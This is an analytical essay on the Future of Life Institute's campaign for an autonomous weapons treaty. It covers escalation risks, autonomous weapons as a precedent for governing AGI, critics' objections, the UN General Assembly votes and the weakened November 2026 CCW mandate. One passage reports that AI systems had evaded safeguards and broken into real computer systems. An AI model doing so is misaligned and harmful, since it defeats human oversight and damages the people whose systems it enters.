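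Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, gave the main reason to expect a fall in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that violence in which only machines are lost has less "political sting" because a country can accept compensation for equipment but not for dead soldiers. This fits what happened in 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate when the aircraft had no crew. But Iran may also have been more willing to fire because the drone had no crew, so the incident shows how removing people can make a clash easier to start as well as to stop.

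The war in Ukraine has not led to a nuclear exchange either, despite the enormous number of drones used in it. That is only weak evidence against Aguirre's scenario, because people still pilot or direct most of those drones, and the scenario requires large autonomous forces on both sides. It seems reasonable to think such forces would increase the risk of accidental escalation between nuclear powers, mainly because of their speed, but any figure for the increase would be a guess.

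This argument also doesn't match the ban that FLI wants most. Aguirre would begin by prohibiting slaughterbots, which he thinks offer major powers little military advantage. The weapons in his escalation scenario fight other weapons, and he would leave the defensive ones legal and settle the rest by negotiation. A treaty that banned only anti-personnel drones could therefore pass in full and barely reduce the risk of autonomous weapons drawing two nuclear powers into war. Reducing that risk would also require his secondary proposals, which are rules on human control, tracking and attribution for the weapons that remain legal.

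### A dry run for governing AGI

Aguirre saw many parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Fear of coming second drives a race in both, and safety suffers. Governments and armies are bound to be involved in weapons and may well be involved in AGI, and work on both is likely to be secret. The danger in both comes from incompetence in early versions and from competence in later ones. It is also unclear who is responsible for what a machine decides, and people may be unable to predict what the machine does or stop it.

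He expected the institutions for governing AGI to develop from earlier efforts. Existing bodies, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets standards for AI, tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice in handling the national rivalries that would matter most in a race for AGI. Autonomous weapons looked like the easiest place to start, because AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them and no strong lobby was defending them. The host of a Future of Life Institute podcast with Scharre likewise described governing these weapons as a "possibly critical first step" towards international cooperation on AI.

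The critic who had challenged his figures replied that the opportunity would shrink as the weapons became more useful in battle. That was a good forecast. By 2026 SpaceX was competing to build software for drone swarms, and the Pentagon had announced a command for autonomous warfare. Negotiating a treaty may still be useful practice, but it is no longer an easy first exercise.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss their worries about AGI, raised other objections. One reader saw at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that private firms might well build AGI with little military involvement, and that the weapons precedent would then matter less, but he still thought it sensible to plan for several scenarios.

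Events have mostly supported the objection. Companies build the most capable AI systems, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them asked the UN to regulate the technology, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The remedies FLI now wants are also aimed at companies. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, demanded that every country license AI systems, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and bar firms that fail basic safety requirements from the market. Negotiating limits on drones would teach governments little about how to do any of this.

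But the rivalry between states continues. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director Brakel (2026) urged countries to invest in technology to verify what AI hardware is doing, so that the United States and China could one day make a deal. This proposal is much closer to arms control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that a military may try to dictate terms to a private laboratory long before anyone builds AGI.

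Another LessWrong objection was that a burdensome and pointless treaty would use up goodwill, so that AI companies would come to treat regulators as opponents and resist more important rules later. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill towards international agreements is in fixed supply. He expected each agreement to make the next one easier, though he said that a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on weapons if he had to choose between them. There is no autonomous weapons treaty yet, so neither prediction can be tested against experience.

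Recent events show that governments did not need a weapons treaty before they turned their attention to advanced AI. Over 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025. In July 2026, staff at rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to "pace" development, according to Fortune (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reported that more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders signed that appeal.

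The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* appeared on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories, mostly presidents and prime ministers, represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before companies release models and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They said they were acting because AI systems had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and they did not mention autonomous weapons.

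This counts against the strong form of the precedent argument, in which governments must first learn to cooperate on weapons. Alarming incidents seem to have moved governments faster than a decade of practice in Geneva. But a call to "explore" an institution binds nobody, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's claim was about binding agreements between military rivals, and the statement is not evidence that these are possible without practice. The weapons talks have not shown that such agreements are possible either. States again failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, which is a discouraging result so far if the talks count as practice.

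The LessWrong readers also doubted that anyone could draw a workable line. A rule that a human must stay in the loop might change very little if the human presses "confirm" without understanding the decision. One reader thought FLI should have written a workable proposal before it started campaigning. Aguirre replied that good ideas had emerged once experts with different views met, and that a difficult task can still be worth doing. The worry about human oversight looks more serious after the AI-assisted targeting in the war against Iran. A ban on particular weapons, such as slaughterbots, would avoid some of this difficulty because it depends less on how carefully a person reviews each decision.

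The harshest criticism came from another reader, who said that if policymakers came to distrust FLI over weapons, they might not listen to it about AGI. This reader thought most regulation did more harm than good and compared FLI's output to that of environmental campaigners, with viral videos and strong rhetoric but little careful analysis. Aguirre answered that doing nothing is also a policy, since armies will adopt some rules on autonomous weapons whether or not anyone campaigns. He thought the right comparison was with arms control, such as the ban on biological weapons. In his view, a well-made treaty would do mild harm at worst, while an arms race could do terrible harm.

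FLI appears to have kept its access to governments, six of which co-sponsored a forum with it in New York in September 2026. The biological weapons ban is a weaker precedent for an AGI agreement than Aguirre suggests. The Soviet Union signed the ban in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections that could have uncovered it. An agreement to limit AI would also be of little use if a country could break it in secret.

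### Whether the cause deserves priority

Bogosian argued in 2017 that effective altruists should not take up the cause. He thought that AGI would have such broad uses that restricting AI in one or two areas would hardly slow a race, and that no army was then at the forefront of AI research. He also saw a benefit in military AI, since engineers would have to meet especially strict standards for machines that kill, and civilian developers could learn from their work. He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army. A reader of the post replied that the more AI matters to armies, the harder it is for states to share information and coordinate. The reply is more convincing than Bogosian's hope about standards, given that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings for the Pentagon.

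Bogosian's longer second post, *On AI weapons*, published under his username (kbog 2019), concluded that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, though he thought a neutral view was defensible. If half the people killed in a war are civilians and machines replace all the soldiers, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. This is a fair answer to the claim that bloodless wars would be more common, but it leaves out the small chance of a nuclear war, which dominates Aguirre's calculation.

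Bogosian, who opposed the campaign, thought the debate should move to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Soldiers helped recent revolutions in Sudan and Armenia by breaking with their governments, and obedient machines would not do that. He was unsure whether making rebellion harder would be bad overall, but he saw some risk of severe autocracy. Aguirre was also unsure how the weapons would affect the stability of governments. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. This may be a more direct link between autonomous weapons and existential risk than either of the two that Aguirre emphasised.

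Others shared FLI's worry but proposed a different remedy. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), Christian Ruhl advised philanthropic donors to concentrate on the likelihood of nuclear war and of conflict between great powers. He wrote for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises such donors, which published his executive summary as *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. He recommended working with the few states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of seeking a binding ban that everyone would join. The aim would be confidence-building measures, modest steps such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises that make rivals less likely to misread each other. These suit the escalation problem better than a ban on slaughterbots does and do not need every government's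 consent, but they would do little to protect a minority whose own government had bought the drones.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ranked the dangers similarly. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years, and judged that drone swarms were unlikely to cause one soon, partly because a 2019 forecast put military purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. That reason is now much weaker, since Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year, although most of them need a pilot. They saw "significantly higher" catastrophic potential where military AI is combined with nuclear weapons and their command systems. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still allow an AI program that advises a president on whether to launch nuclear weapons.

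In work presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues also feared that autonomous weapons would make the world less stable. They thought it would be best if nobody ever developed such weapons, but they believed that too many already existed and that armies found them too useful to accept a ban. They argued that the weapons states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They wanted AI researchers to warn policymakers and the public, and to influence how armies use autonomous weapons.

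Their rule is more favorable to FLI's treaty than they suggest. If Aguirre is right that slaughterbots are of little use to major powers, then they are inhumane and not very effective for the governments whose consent matters most, so a ban might be achievable. A ban is much less likely for the autonomous weapons that pose the greatest risk of war between nuclear powers, because those countries' generals value them.

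## The campaign for a treaty at the United Nations

The parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014. In December 2016, at their Fifth Review Conference, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to a UN record reposted by Longterm Wiki. The group's first session was cancelled, so it did not meet until November 2017, in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots hosted an event there the week of the meeting, at which Russell showed *Slaughterbots* to delegates.

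Progress was slow. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At the next review conference, in 2021, most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the few that did not could block it. In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, as its Dutch chair noted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group was to agree on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

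### What FLI did and what it now asks for

FLI's diplomatic work has been fairly conventional. It made statements to the expert group, sent written submissions to the UN, briefed diplomats and took part in regional meetings, where small states could agree on a common position without the major military powers present. Tallinn spoke at a large conference that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024.

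FLI also commissions opinion polls. In one from October 2026, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The figure probably overstates support for FLI's own proposal, since someone can favour "control" without wanting a ban.

FLI's position has changed since 2015. It now supports a two-part treaty much like the one the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2021. The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict or control. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate, and rules for human supervision. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for very similar prohibitions days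 before the November conference, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026).

The 2015 letter called for a ban only on "offensive" weapons. That ban might have allowed a sentry gun that shoots intruders at a border by itself, since the gun is arguably defensive, but the newer proposal would prohibit it because it targets people. A drone that hunts tanks is offensive, so the 2015 ban would have covered it if it lacked meaningful human control. The newer proposal could allow tank-hunting drones within limits. Its distinction is easier to apply because engineers can say what a weapon is designed to recognise, whereas almost any weapon can be used for both attack and defence.

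### The votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them a few weeks later. The totals below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
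| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | |

The first resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect views and write a report. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). The second set up talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 the sponsors asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The text of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

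The resolutions became more demanding while support stayed roughly level. The rise in the full Assembly from 152 votes to 166 was mostly due to attendance. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists five countries whose votes in the full Assembly lifted the 2024 total above the committee's 161, and the committee's total had fallen since 2023. The more important change was that the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted no in 2026, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

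These totals also exaggerate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), 130 countries favour a treaty. More than 70 signed joint statements in September 2026 saying they were ready to start negotiating one in November. That is barely more than the 70 that made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023), but the new statements committed their signatories to more.

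### From the experts' report to the Review Conference

The secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. The expert group's last session before that deadline ended on 4 September 2026 with a report that all its members accepted. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged members that week to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but they weakened it. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

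The report still contained more than the group had ever agreed on. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, requires "control and human judgment" to comply with them, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Among the remaining gaps, France noted that states had not settled how to review a weapon after someone modifies it, or how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission, a question that matters a great deal for weapons that learn.

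On 23 September FLI cosponsored a forum in New York with six countries (Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines), the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers called for negotiations to begin in November. Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, said that states had agreed on a draft text and that the "clear next step" was to negotiate a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). States had agreed on the text, but on the understanding that it did not commit them to a treaty.

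In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had done much the same in 2024, when it forced the annual meeting into informal mode (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). This time too, delegates talked informally to get around the veto, and Russia kept out observers, including the European Union.

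The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold clearly favors a treaty, and he published the account in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for one. He relies partly on unnamed people for what happened in private, but press reports confirm the outcome and Russia's obstruction.

Early in the week, according to Løvold, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" rather than "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, mainly to specify and codify existing law, though nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.

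During the night the proposed agreement became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 the proposal was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, and the experts are to report in 2028.

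The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners think. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the experts on autonomous weapons don't know whether they are writing a treaty or guidelines. Any one state can stop them from choosing a treaty.

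### The reasons Russia and the United States gave

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

The American position has a similar basis. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States argued that humanitarian law already supplies the prohibitions and regulations, so states should spell out how it applies to these weapons. In 2023 the State Department had said it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States worried that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that complied with it. In September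 2026 the American delegate said the experts needed more time on legal and technical questions, and "almost certainly a multi-year mandate". In November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The argument that existing law is enough is weaker than it looks. The law forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't say how much a person must know before a machine fires. Two armies can apply it in good faith and disagree about whether using the same drone is lawful. Russia wants to let each state define human control, which would leave that disagreement in place.

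The worry about compliance is more serious. A drone that needs human permission to attack may differ from one that doesn't by only a line of software, which an inspector cannot see from outside and an army can change overnight. FLI's proposal is no easier to verify than any other. This difficulty is a reason to work on verification, and perhaps to expect cheating, but it does not explain why a state would refuse even to negotiate. The request for more time is also fair, given the gaps France listed, though negotiators could have worked on those gaps just as well as experts can.

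Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, in addition to Russia and the United States (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Even without Russia's veto, the result might still have fallen short of what the campaigners wanted.

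### "An empty agreement" or "a significant achievement"

In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". According to ABC News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded to the Associated Press that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

Nakamitsu has a point. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, whereas the old one was only for elements of an instrument, and it does not rule out a treaty. But she runs the UN office that supports these talks and has a strong reason to keep states in them. At the New York forum she had said she wanted an instrument that would "actually regulate", and the decision does not guarantee that.

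Tegmark's view of what the campaign needed is more accurate, though "empty" is too strong. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", but the states accepted one anyway. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules had feared leaving with nothing.

### Leaving the CCW

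Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". There are precedents for negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, which they signed in Ottawa the next year. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. The General Assembly can also open negotiations by a vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

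The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these treaties. The landmine ban still did a lot of good. More than 160 countries joined, legal trade in the mines nearly stopped, and for many years the United States barely used them. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban when they came to fear a Russian attack. This suggests that stigma restrains armies less once they think they need a weapon.

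Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban effectively than landmines. Many countries that once made landmines joined the ban on them, so it closed factories. Several of the states that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November are leading drone makers and would presumably stay outside a new treaty. A treaty without the United States also could not control the sale of American chips like the one in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. It could still stop its members from making or buying anti-personnel drones, or letting others station them on their soil. That would protect some people from their own governments, and it might make the weapons disreputable elsewhere.

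Not every state that supports a treaty wants to move the talks outside the convention. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but in September it warned against such a move because it would deepen divisions. Panama was more impatient, doubting the value of an expert group that repeated ten years of discussion. It proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if the mandate stayed much the same. Russia has called a move to other forums "counterproductive", an understandable objection since it would lose its veto.

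For that reason, preparing to leave may be more useful than leaving at once. If 70 or more governments had a conference ready, with a host and a date, Russia and the United States would have to choose between helping to shape a treaty and letting others write it. In November the majority had no alternative ready and gave way at 3:30 a.m. But the threat to leave works only if enough states would carry it out, and the major powers may not care about a treaty they never intend to join.

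### How much of this is FLI's doing

Much of the process would probably have happened without FLI. Stop Killer Robots was campaigning before the institute existed, and states had agreed in 2013 to hold their first talks. The ICRC proposed the best-known version of the two-part treaty and, with Guterres, the 2026 deadline. Austria led the work on the General Assembly resolutions, and the seven states that proposed negotiations in October wrote the mandate that other states then weakened.

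FLI's distinctive contributions were the researchers' signatures, the film and access to well-known scientists. The 2015 letter came 17 months before governments created the expert group and may have helped bring that about, but other campaigners were lobbying for the same decision. By 2026 FLI had enough standing to cosponsor a forum with ministers, though the forum did not change the positions of the governments that mattered most.

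In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared Stop Killer Robots with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They judged that it was unlikely to succeed because it had copied the strategies of those campaigns, although autonomous weapons are a different problem. A landmine is an object that a treaty can name, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer recommended changing the forum, the arguments and the design of the rules. FLI's proposal partly follows the last recommendation, since it regulates what a weapon targets and how people control it. The film instead gives the public an object to fear, which makes for better publicity than a rule about functions, but viewers learn little from it about most of the weapons that states were discussing in Geneva.

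Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes the successes of activist AI researchers to their shared culture and bargaining power. Companies need scarce experts and cannot easily ignore them. That helps to explain why a boycott could sway a South Korean university in weeks, while a letter with thousands of signatures has not produced a treaty in eleven years. Researchers can refuse to work for an employer, but they have nothing comparable to withhold from a foreign ministry. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, and it is hard to see what FLI could have done in Geneva to change that.
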